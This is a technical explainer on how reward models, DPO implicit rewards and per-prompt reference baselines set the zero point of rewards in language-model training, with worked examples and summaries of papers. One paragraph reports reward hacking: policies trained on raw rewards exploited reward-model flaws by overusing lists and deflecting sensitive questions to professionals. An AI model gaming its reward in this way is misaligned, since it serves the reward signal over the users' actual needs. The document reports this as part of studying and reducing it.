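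The last column contains the implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues obtain them with a *projection*, which takes any reward in the class and subtracts its own β · log Z(x). They prove in Theorem 1 that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β · log(π/π_ref) if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

They also prove that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose that r̂ and r̂ + f(x) could both be written in this form, with policies π and π′. Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be 0. Because probabilities must sum to one, the reward has a single zero point for each prompt, which comparisons between responses can't determine.

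*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) works in the other direction, starting from a policy. The policy's implicit reward has a partition function Z(x) of 1. Adding any amount C(x) to that reward changes Z(x) to exp(C(x)/β) without changing the optimal policy. So a separate reward model would usually learn a reward whose Z(x) is not 1.

Theorem 1 assumes that the policy can take any form. In a real language model, however, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so changing one response's probability changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the implicit rewards of such a model are only a subset of all possible rewards. If none of them matches the raters' preferences, DPO can only find an approximation, and r̂ = r − V(x) no longer holds exactly for the reward r behind those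 preferences.

### Why the levels can't all rise

Some properties of r̂ follow from the rules of probability alone. They hold for every policy, including a badly trained one, as long as the reference policy assigns every response a nonzero probability.

Dividing r̂ by β and exponentiating gives π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which the policy has changed the response's probability. Averaging this factor over the reference policy's responses gives

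Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

So the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is 1 on every prompt. For the condolence notes, the two factors are 1.76 and 0.24, which average 1. If some responses have positive implicit rewards, others must have negative ones, because any probability one response gains must come from other responses.

The same average limits how common high scores can be. If a share p of the reference policy's responses scored at least t, they would contribute at least p · exp(t/β) to the average, which is 1, so p can't exceed exp(−t/β). At β = 0.1, at most one in 22,000 of the reference policy's responses can have an implicit reward of 1 or more. Because this bound is the same for every prompt, the level of the implicit reward has a meaning that carries over between prompts, but that meaning concerns how unusual a response is for the reference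 policy.

The property also holds partway through a response. Language models write one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The implicit reward is therefore a sum with one term per token:

r̂(x,y) = Σ_t β · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that the running total after any token is the soft value of r̂ over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Before the first token the total is 0, which corresponds to an average of 1 for exp(r̂/β). After the last token it is r̂ itself.

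### Why a high average means movement

Averaging r̂ over responses drawn from the trained policy gives

E_π[ β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A policy's average implicit reward on its own responses is the penalty term from the training objective, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

The direction in which a policy moves doesn't affect its average implicit reward. The optimal policy for the condolence request writes the warm note 88% of the time and has an average implicit reward of 0.16. Swapping the labels in the training data would teach the policy to write the curt note 88% of the time. Its average implicit reward would still be 0.16, but its average reward under model A would be −0.38 instead of 0.38. Each policy's own output gets a high implicit reward on average because r̂ compares the policy's current probabilities with those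 it had before training.

Comparisons between prompts need the same caution. If the average implicit reward is higher on one prompt than on another, training changed the policy more on the first, but the final answers to that prompt aren't necessarily better. The reference policy's answers to the first prompt may have varied more in quality, or it may have already given one answer to the second most of the time.

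The average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference policy is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero or negative. It is −0.22 for the two notes. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe draws both responses in each training pair from the reference policy, and their code logs each response's r̂ as its reward during training. On new pairs drawn in the same way, the expected implicit reward is below zero for any policy that differs from the reference policy, even one that has improved, so a negative average on such pairs isn't by itself a sign of failure.

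### Why a likely answer can't score high

No probability can exceed 1, so the trained policy can raise a response's probability from π_ref(y|x) to 1 at most. This puts a ceiling on the implicit reward:

r̂(x,y) ≤ −β · log π_ref(y|x).

Suppose the reference policy answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward of "Canberra" can't exceed about 0.01. A correct answer can score close to zero because the reference policy already gives it most of the time. A filter that kept only responses with an implicit reward above 0.1 would drop this answer however the policy was trained.

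The implicit reward has no matching lower limit. Model A's gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" was 4, for a predicted preference of 98%. The optimal policy has to reproduce that gap while the reward for "Canberra" stays at or below 0.01, so "Sydney" must score about −3.99. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from penalizing the wrong answer, whose probability falls by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

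Large gaps of this kind aren't rare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that in practice one response often strictly dominates another, with a preference probability close to 1.

For long responses, the ceiling on the implicit reward is too high to limit it in practice. If a response has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole response is 0.5²⁰⁰ and the ceiling at β = 0.1 is 13.9. To reach it, the policy would have to write exactly those 200 tokens every time. A policy that spreads its probability over many wordings of a good answer stays well below it. The ceiling therefore adds a difference between prompts that is unrelated to quality, since an essay can score far above zero but a short, predictable answer can't.

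### The implicit reward as an advantage

In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is its value minus a baseline for the situation in which the agent takes it. Several papers interpret DPO's implicit reward as an advantage, including *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). If the action is a whole response, its value is its reward and the baseline is V(x), so the advantage is again r − V(x).

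The same interpretation also applies to single tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that β times the optimal policy's log-ratio for a token equals the token's own reward plus the change in soft value from before the token to after it. When the only reward comes at the end of the response, a token in the middle scores above zero if it improves the prospects of the finished response.

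Unlike an ordinary advantage, which averages zero over the policy's actions because it subtracts the policy's expected value, this one averages β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) over the policy's responses. The V(x) it subtracts is the expected reward minus the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Zhang adds that the advantage reading describes an exact fit, which training a neural network may not reach. Even with an exact fit, the log-ratio gives only differences in value, and recovering the reward requires adding V(x). The two policies' probabilities don't determine V(x), because it contains the same arbitrary offset as the reward.

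## How do the two scores differ on the same prompts?

The reference-response score s subtracts the reference response's reward from an answer's reward, and the optimal policy's implicit reward r̂ subtracts the soft value V(x) instead. Two answers to the same prompt therefore have the same gap under both scores, but the scores can rank answers to different prompts in opposite orders.

Checking either order against quality takes an example in which the quality is known. Assume that the rewards on two prompts share one scale, so that an answer with a reward of 3 is better than an answer to the other prompt with a reward of 2. Prompt A is easy for the reference policy, which writes a good answer 90% of the time. Prompt B is hard, and the reference policy writes a good answer only 10% of the time. With β = 1, the formulas for the optimal policy give these values:

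| Prompt | Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 3 | 90% | 99.4% | 0.10 |
| A | Bad | 0 | 10% | 0.6% | −2.90 |
| B | Good | 2 | 10% | 45% | 1.51 |
| B | Bad | 0 | 90% | 55% | −0.49 |

The last column is the reward minus the prompt's soft value:

V(A) = log(0.9 · e³ + 0.1 · e⁰) = log 18.18 = 2.90

V(B) = log(0.1 · e² + 0.9 · e⁰) = log 1.64 = 0.49

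The good answer to A is the best of the four, but its implicit reward is far below that of the good answer to B. The reference policy already wrote the good answer to A nine times out of ten, so training could raise its probability by a factor of only 1.1, while the good answer to B became 4.5 times as likely. The two bad answers have the same reward, but their implicit rewards differ by 2.41.

The two scores also rank the prompts in opposite order when averaged over the optimal policy's own responses. The average implicit reward is 0.08 on A and 0.41 on B, while the average reward is 2.98 on A and 0.90 on B. Someone who used average implicit reward to find prompts the policy handles well would pick B, where more than half of its answers are bad.

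The average implicit reward includes only the part of each gain in average reward that lies above the soft value, so it doesn't measure the full improvement from training. On A, training raised the average reward by 0.28, from 2.70 to 2.98, but only 0.08 of that gain is above the soft value of 2.90. On B, the average reward rose by 0.70, so the implicit averages rank A and B correctly by improvement in this case.

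### The same answers under other zeros

The reversal also occurs outside DPO. This table shows the two good answers' scores under five choices of zero point. The third row assumes enough samples that their mean matches the reference policy's true average.

| Zero for each prompt | Zero on A | Zero on B | Good answer to A | Good answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw reward) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
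| Soft value | 2.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Mean reward of reference samples | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Reward of the most likely response | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward of a canned answer worth 0 on both | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

B's answer ranks first whether the zero is the soft value, the sample mean or the most likely response. Each of these zeros is higher on the prompt where the reference policy does better, which is the effect of reference strength described earlier for s. The most likely response is the extreme case, since on A it is the good answer itself, which therefore scores exactly 0.

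With a single random sample as the reference, which answer ranks higher depends on the sample drawn. B's answer ranks higher 81% of the time, A's 10%, and the two tie 9% of the time.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated their HelpSteer selection test on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, so compliance means the same thing on every prompt. They had six responses to each of 541 prompts. All six responses complied on 218 prompts, and none did on 54. Subtracting the mean reward of reference responses lowered the compliance rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. Compliant answers to the easy instructions were probably in the same position as the good answer to A.

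Scoring against the canned answer gives 3 and 2, the right order and numbers, but only because the example assumes that the canned answer is worth the same on both prompts. If every answer to B, including the canned one, were really worth 2 more than the table shows, the good answer to B would be worth 4, more than the good answer to A. This could happen if a safe non-answer did little harm on B but wasted an urgent opportunity on A. The comparisons within each prompt would not change, so scoring against the canned answer would still give 3 and 2, and only evidence from outside those comparisons could reveal the mistake.

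Subtracting any of the zeros in the table, except the raw reward's, removes arbitrary offsets. Adding 5 to every reward on A raises the good answer's reward from 3 to 8, the soft value from 2.90 to 7.90 and each of the other three zeros by 5, so the good answer's four centred scores are still 0.10, 0.3, 0 and 3. Centring also removes real differences between prompts. If we replaced A with a prompt to which every answer was worth 5 points more, the centred scores would again be the same.

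### How β moves the zero

The soft value and the mean of the reference samples summarise the same set of rewards. They gave similar scores in the table, and β determines how similar. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's responses, so it can be calculated without knowing which response received which reward.

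A result in Dymetman (2026), *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, explains the two limits of V(x) given earlier. Write λ for 1/β, and m(λ) for the average reward of the policy that is optimal at that setting. As λ grows, log Z(x) grows at the rate m(λ). At λ = 0 the penalty is infinitely strong, the optimal policy is the reference policy, and log Z(x) is 0. Summing the growth up to 1/β and multiplying by β gives

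V(x) = β · ∫ m(λ) dλ, with λ running from 0 to 1/β.

The soft value V(x) is therefore the average of the mean rewards of all the optimal policies between the reference policy and the one for the chosen β. If β is large, these policies are all close to the reference policy, so V(x) is close to the reference policy's mean reward. As β gets smaller, most of them almost always write the best available response, so V(x) approaches the maximum reward.

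The first correction to the large-β limit comes from the same formula. Near λ = 0, m(λ) rises from the reference mean at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the reference policy. The average value of λ over the range is 1/(2β), so for large β

V(x) ≈ mean reward + variance / (2β).

The variance is 0.81 on A and 0.36 on B. At β = 10 the approximation gives 2.74 and 0.22, which match the exact values to two decimals. At β = 1 it gives 3.11 on A, which is above the highest available reward, and 0.38 on B, where the exact value is 0.49. The approximation is too high on A and too low on B because the next term, which it omits, depends on the skew of the rewards. A has mostly high rewards with an occasional low one, and B has the reverse. *DGRO* presents variance / (2β) as an upper limit on the distance between V(x) and the mean. Prompt B is a counterexample at β = 1, where the distance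 is 0.29 and variance / (2β) is 0.18.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | Implicit reward, good answer to A | Implicit reward, good answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 1.77 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.78 |
| Very large | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.80 |

In the last row, the implicit reward is the reference-response score with the sample mean as its zero. At the other end of the table, where β is small, a good answer's reward has almost no effect on its implicit reward. The best response almost reaches the ceiling described earlier, −β · log p, where p is its probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.01 for p = 0.9 and 0.23 for p = 0.1, and these implicit rewards would be the same if the good answers had rewards of 30 and 20.

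The rarer the best responses are, the smaller β has to be. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the ceiling is 1.4 even at β = 0.1, so the soft value could still be well below the maximum reward.

Samples may also miss a rare good answer. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate V(x) from N sampled solutions to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the estimate approaches the share of correct solutions as β grows. As β shrinks, it approaches 1 if any of the N solutions is correct and stays at 0 if none is. Their main experiments used eight samples per problem. On prompt B, eight samples would contain no good answer 43% of the time. The estimated soft value would then be 0 at every β, and the good answer would appear to score 2 instead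 of 1.51.

### Converting one score into the other

Because both scores preserve gaps, a subtraction turns implicit rewards into reference-response scores. For the optimal policy, V(x) cancels:

r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y_ref) = (r(x,y) − V(x)) − (r(x,y_ref) − V(x)) = s(x,y).

If the bad answer is the reference response on each prompt, the good answer scores 0.10 − (−2.90) = 3.00 on A and 1.51 − (−0.49) = 2.00 on B. These scores are the same as with the canned answer as the reference, because the bad answers are also worth 0.

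The conversion requires β and the log-probabilities of y and y_ref under both the trained policy and the reference policy. These are the inputs to the DPO loss, with y as the preferred response and y_ref as the rejected one, so the calculation needs no reward model.

For a set of reference responses, the average of their implicit rewards replaces r̂(x,y_ref). The average over all responses the reference policy might write is −0.20 on A and −0.29 on B. Subtracting it from 0.10 and 1.51 gives 0.30 and 1.80, the same scores as when the mean reward was used as zero. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) centres log-ratios in this way to compare several training algorithms that handle the normalising term differently.

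Going in the other direction takes more information. The formula is

r̂(x,y) = s(x,y) − β · log E_ref[exp(s(x,y′)/β)],

where y′ stands for responses drawn from the reference policy. A single reference response is enough to compute s, but converting s into r̂ requires the scores of many other responses to the prompt. Two answers with the same s on different prompts can therefore have very different implicit rewards.

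These results are exact only for the optimal policy. Suppose training on B stops when the policy writes the good answer 30% of the time instead of 45%. The implicit rewards are then 1.10 and −0.25. Their difference, 1.35, is how much training has raised the log-odds of the good answer so far, while the reward model's s is still 2.

### What the three scores make comparable

The earlier distinction between rankings, gaps and levels now applies to all three scores. The last column again assumes an optimal policy.

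| Comparison | Raw reward r | Reference-response score s | Implicit reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers to one prompt | Valid | Valid, same order | Valid, same order |
| Gaps on different prompts | Comparable as log-odds of preference | Same gaps | Same gaps, using the β from training |
| Levels on different prompts | Not determined by the comparisons, though a trained network's levels may be informative | Comparable as log-odds of beating each prompt's own reference | Comparable as the change in each response's probability, times β |

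Prompt-level terms don't affect the ranking row, which is why *Reward Auditor* drops the partition function when it compares responses to one prompt. In the bottom row, the levels of both centred scores have a definite meaning on every prompt, but neither measures quality. The good answer to A is much better than B's, even though it is only slightly more likely than it was before training.

In the middle row, "comparable" refers to preference odds. The gap of 3 on A means that 95% of choices favour the good answer, and the gap of 2 on B means that 88% do. The larger gap is also the larger improvement here because the example assumes that the rewards measure quality, but this isn't guaranteed with real preference data.

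Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that makes the problem explicit. In this version, raters perceive quality with some noise, and the amount of noise differs between prompts. With q for true quality, as before, and n(x) for the size of the noise, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

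P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂)) / n(x) ).

A reward model trained with the ordinary loss learns a gap equal to the quality difference divided by the noise. Doubling both would leave every rater's choices unchanged, so the model can learn only their ratio from those choices. Suppose the good answers to prompts A and B are both 3 units better than the bad ones, but the noise is 1 on A and 1.5 on B, perhaps because B's instructions are unclear. The learned gaps are then 3 and 2, as in the example, although the improvements are equal.

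Subtracting a reference removes a term added to the rewards, but the noise divides the rewards, so both s and r̂ keep the distortion. A developer who selects training pairs with large gaps will therefore tend to choose prompts where raters agree, and may pass over prompts where a better answer would matter more.

Uneven noise also affects the policy, because extra noise within one prompt has the same effect as a larger β. If the noise on B doubles, the learned gap falls from 2 to 1 and the predicted preference from 88% to 73%. The optimal policy then produces the good answer 23% of the time instead of 45%, even though the answer is just as good.

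One remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. Khorasani and colleagues treat the stated strength as a known margin and prove that the margin from a single pair of responses can never separate noise from quality on a prompt. With three responses, margins can separate them only if no set of numbers, one per response, has differences equal to all three margins. Margins of 1 for the first over the second, 1 for the second over the third and 3 for the first over the third meet this condition, but they wouldn't if the last margin were 2. The proof also assumes that the model's comparison scores are known, and strength labels don't provide them.

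Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair, so they train a small network to predict a relative noise scale from features of the prompt. On 800 test prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the predicted scales won 57.7% of comparisons against one trained with the scale fixed at 1, with a reward model as judge. The gain suggests that prompts differ in some way that DPO's single scale does not capture. They do not call this difference noise, because the fitted scale may also reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it.

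*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting feedback on the size of an improvement, with a rater's willingness to pay as one possible measure, and reports that models trained on such feedback scored higher on preference-based benchmarks. Payments would measure the gaps between answers in the same unit across prompts. But if raters still compared only answers to the same prompt, their payments would still not determine each prompt's reward level.

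## Does subtracting a reference response change what reinforcement learning learns?

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on the reference-response score s instead of the raw reward r changes every response's score, but in theory it doesn't change what the policy learns.

Subtracting the reference response's reward, b(x), does not change the best policy, because b(x) depends only on the prompt. If plain subtraction improves the trained model, it must do so by changing how training approaches that policy.

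### Why the average training step stays the same

Training moves the policy in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the objective fastest. The gradient of the average reward is

E_π[ r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) ],

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the model's parameters must change to raise the log-probability of y fastest. Each sampled response therefore becomes more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if its reward is negative. Subtracting b(x) from the reward removes b(x) · E_π[∇log π(y|x)] from the gradient. This term is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

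E_π[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the same argument to the full objective, replacing r with r − β · log(π/π_ref). The argument requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out. A reference response chosen before training meets this condition. The policy must also learn from its own fresh samples. Han and Hu's *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the cancellation fails when training uses another policy's samples and truncates the weights that correct for the mismatch.

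The condolence request shows what subtraction does change. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of writing the warm note, and initially writes that note 50% of the time. Sampling the warm note then changes the parameter by half that note's reward, and sampling the curt note changes it by minus half that note's reward. The penalty contributes nothing yet, because the policy still equals the reference policy.

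| Reward used | Warm note's reward | Curt note's reward | Step after sampling warm | Step after sampling curt | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| Either model, minus the curt note's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average step is the same in all three rows, but the individual steps differ. Under model B, sampling the curt note makes it more likely, because its reward is positive. Only the larger step from sampling the warm note makes up for this. The steps have a standard deviation of 1.5 under model B and 0.25 after the subtraction, so training on model B's raw rewards would need 36 times as many samples to estimate the average step as precisely.

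With enough samples, then, the baseline should hardly matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The researchers replaced the mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, only correct answers changed the policy, and with a constant of 1, only wrong answers did. Both versions did about as well as standard GRPO on science problems, with either 8 or 1,024 training examples.

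### How subtraction can still help

Subtracting a reference response's reward may reduce noise, and it may also make the critic's task easier. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the experiments below, trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward, and subtracts its prediction from the reward each response gets. If the critic were perfect, its prediction would include the per-prompt offset and the offset would cancel, but a real critic has to learn the offset.

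Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can make different updates for two rewards that differ only by a per-prompt offset, if the critic starts from the same state in both cases. A critic that starts by predicting 0 for the condolence request is right on average under model A but 3 points too low under model B. Until the critic learns this offset, PPO treats both notes as better than expected under model B. The problem may be smaller in practice, because developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which may already reflect some of the offset.

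Wu and colleagues' method, P3O, needs no critic. It samples two responses to each prompt and trains on the difference between their rewards, so each response is in effect the other's reference. With GPT-4 as judge, P3O's answers to questions from a public dialogue dataset won 57.0% of comparisons with PPO's. P3O also differs from PPO in updating whole responses rather than single tokens, so subtracting the other response's reward may not explain all of this advantage.

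A baseline can also affect which policy a finite training run produces. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trained policies to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It compared two baselines, one above and one below the variance-minimizing baseline by the same amount, so the gradient's variance was the same for both. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly settled on a single option, sometimes the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best option, though they could take longer.

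Model B's row of the table shows why. When the baseline is low, most scores are positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to sample. A high baseline makes most scores negative, which keeps the policy trying alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites such findings as a sign that discouraging early commitment may matter more than reducing noise.

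This suggests that subtracting a weak reference response, such as a canned refusal on a helpfulness task, would make the policy more likely to commit early, and that subtracting a strong one would make it less likely to. But Chung and colleagues used small problems and a different gradient method, and PPO's critic would remove much of the difference as it learned the new reward level.

### Contrastive rewards

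Shen and colleagues made an early attempt to improve PPO by subtraction. Their *contrastive reward* is a response's reward minus the mean reward of k responses from the starting model. They trained Llama 7B, a small open model, and compared the results with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the pairs on which it declared a tie or contradicted itself. With k = 5, the outcomes against PPO were:

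| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 59.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| Safety | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

The contrastive reward did better on every task, but the figures aren't very precise. The first three tasks had about 100 test prompts each, so the 17.7-point margin on harmlessness has a standard error of about 7 points. The paper also has reporting errors. The summarisation figures add up to 103%, and a second set of helpfulness results (58% wins, 35% losses) is identical to the results against DPO on summaries.

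Shen and colleagues also rescaled the contrastive reward. They found that subtraction made the rewards smaller, which slowed learning, so they multiplied the result by λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. λ therefore depends on the arbitrary offsets that subtraction had removed. If the raw rewards average 1 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 2. Adding 3 to every raw reward raises λ to 8, although no preference has changed. Rescaling the reward acts like changing β, so the offset affects how far the policy may move from the reference policy. Some of the gain over PPO could come from this rescaling.

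Shen and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for subtraction. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that every response is either good or bad and that the reward model gives it 1 or 0. Let c₀ be the chance that a bad response gets 1, and c₁ the chance that a good response gets 0. For a single baseline response with reward r_base, the theorem states that

E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2 · P(good) − 1).

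They interpret the first factor as giving less weight to prompts where the reward model is unreliable, and the last as giving less weight to hard prompts.

The theorem assumes that r and r_base are independent given the true quality of the new response. Its proof also requires the two rewards to agree equally often whether the new response is good or bad, which fails in a simple case. Suppose training hasn't started, so the policy and the starting model both write good responses 90% of the time, and the reward model makes no mistakes. The average difference in reward must then be 0, but the formula gives 1 · 0.18 · 0.8 = 0.144. The requirement fails here because the two rewards agree 90% of the time when the new response is good but only 10% of the time when it is bad.

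Even where the formula holds, it describes an average over all the responses to a prompt. Subtracting a baseline can change that average without affecting the expected gradient. Training depends on the gap between good and bad responses. Without a baseline, a good response gets an average reward of 1 − c₁ and a bad one gets c₀, so the gap is 1 − c₀ − c₁, and subtracting a baseline does not change it. Unreliable rewards therefore weaken the training signal just as much in ordinary PPO. The claim about hard prompts also fits poorly with Shen and colleagues' experiments, in which the contrastive reward tended to help most on prompts where the starting model scored low.

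*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* includes a cleaner test. The researchers trained one set of models with PPO on raw helpfulness rewards and another on the same rewards minus a reference value for each prompt. The subtraction made no difference to the results, as the invariance argument predicts when training runs for long enough.

### Why a nonlinear transformation needs a zero

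Subtracting a reference response does change what reinforcement learning learns if training then applies a nonlinear function to the reward. The function σ, for example, is steep near 0 and almost flat far from it, so it shrinks the same gap between two rewards by different amounts depending on where the rewards lie. This table applies σ to the rewards of the two condolence notes and gives the optimal policy at β = 0.1, with a reference policy that writes each note half the time.

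| Reward before σ | Gap before σ | Gap after σ | Optimal probability of the warm note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.24 | 92% |
| Model B | 1 | 0.05 | 61% |
| Either model, minus the curt note's reward | 1 | 0.23 | 91% |

Models A and B have the same optimal policy under raw rewards. Applying σ to those rewards makes their optimal policies far apart, entirely because of an offset that the raters' choices can't determine. Subtracting a reference response's reward before applying σ removes the offset, so the two models have the same optimal policy again. The choice of reference then also affects the optimal policy, because it determines which responses fall on the steep part of σ.

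Sorting responses by whether their score is positive or negative is also nonlinear. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to keep improving a reward model while training a policy with it. The method adds a small network that predicts the average reward of the policy's responses to each prompt, and subtracts this prediction from each response's reward. Responses that then score well above zero become positive examples for the reward model, and those well below zero become negative ones. With raw rewards, a prompt with a large enough offset would have only positive or only negative examples. The method raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

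### Training for responses that beat the reference

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives one such function from a definition of what training should achieve. A response counts as good if it beats the reference response, which has probability σ(s). The goal is a policy that writes what the reference policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

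π_ref(y|x) · σ(s(x,y)).

Raising σ(s) to the power 1/β makes the preference for good responses stronger or weaker. The standard objective with a training reward u has an optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β). The two match if

u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) ).

At β = 1, sampling from this optimal policy is equivalent to drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with the probability that it is preferred to the reference response. The partition function Z(x) is then the share of draws that are kept.

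The researchers illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. At β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by e^2.3, or about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are more than ten billion with raw rewards and about 1.1 with the transformed reward. Few people would notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

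The transformation changes little for poor responses, because log σ(s) is almost equal to s well below the reference. Under either reward, a response that beats the reference 1% of the time scores about log 10 higher than one that beats it 0.1% of the time. Training therefore still strongly rewards improving bad responses. Above the reference, log σ(s) levels off towards 0, so further improvement adds less and less reward.

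The researchers tested this on public datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using several strengths of KL penalty. At every distance from the reference policy, models trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model more often than models trained on the raw reward did. This held whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model.

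The transformed reward also reduced *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Policies trained on raw rewards increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists, and answered sensitive questions by telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Policies trained on the transformed reward did both much less often.

Both parts of the transformation were necessary. On the helpfulness task, applying log σ without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using the raw reward. Skipping the subtraction is the same as using 0 as the reference on every prompt, which may be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has learned to write good answers, and if it is too high, log σ is nearly a straight line and has almost no effect.

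### Adding rewards as a logical AND

The transformation also gives a meaning to the sum of several rewards. If s₁ is a response's helpfulness score and s₂ its harmlessness score, then

log σ(s₁) + log σ(s₂) = log( σ(s₁) · σ(s₂) ).

If raters' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the product of the two probabilities is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. The two qualities may still be related across responses. For example, a refusal can be safe but useless.

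With raw rewards, by contrast, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. In the researchers' example, one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both qualities. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Each response's log-odds add up to 4.4, so training on the sum of raw rewards favours neither. The balanced response has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, and the other about 45%, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

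In the combined experiment, a response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in PPO training and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples. Selection involves no training, so a less noisy gradient or a better critic can't explain the improvement there. However, this definition of a win favours the transformed sum, which rewards balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

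As PPO moved the policy further from the reference policy, the results with raw rewards got worse, and the transformed sum's advantage over them grew. The researchers attribute the advantage near the reference policy mainly to the AND effect, and the larger advantage further away to less reward hacking.

### Using the chance of winning as the reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and use the win probability σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. Rewards under their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), are therefore always between 0 and 1. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The table shows how often each trained model beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for length.

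| Reward used in PPO | Uses a per-prompt reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | Yes | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | No | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid with the 85th percentile as reference | Yes | 47.6% |
| Raw reward | No | 0.1% |
| Reward divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | No | 0.03% |
| Reward clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | No | 0.0% |

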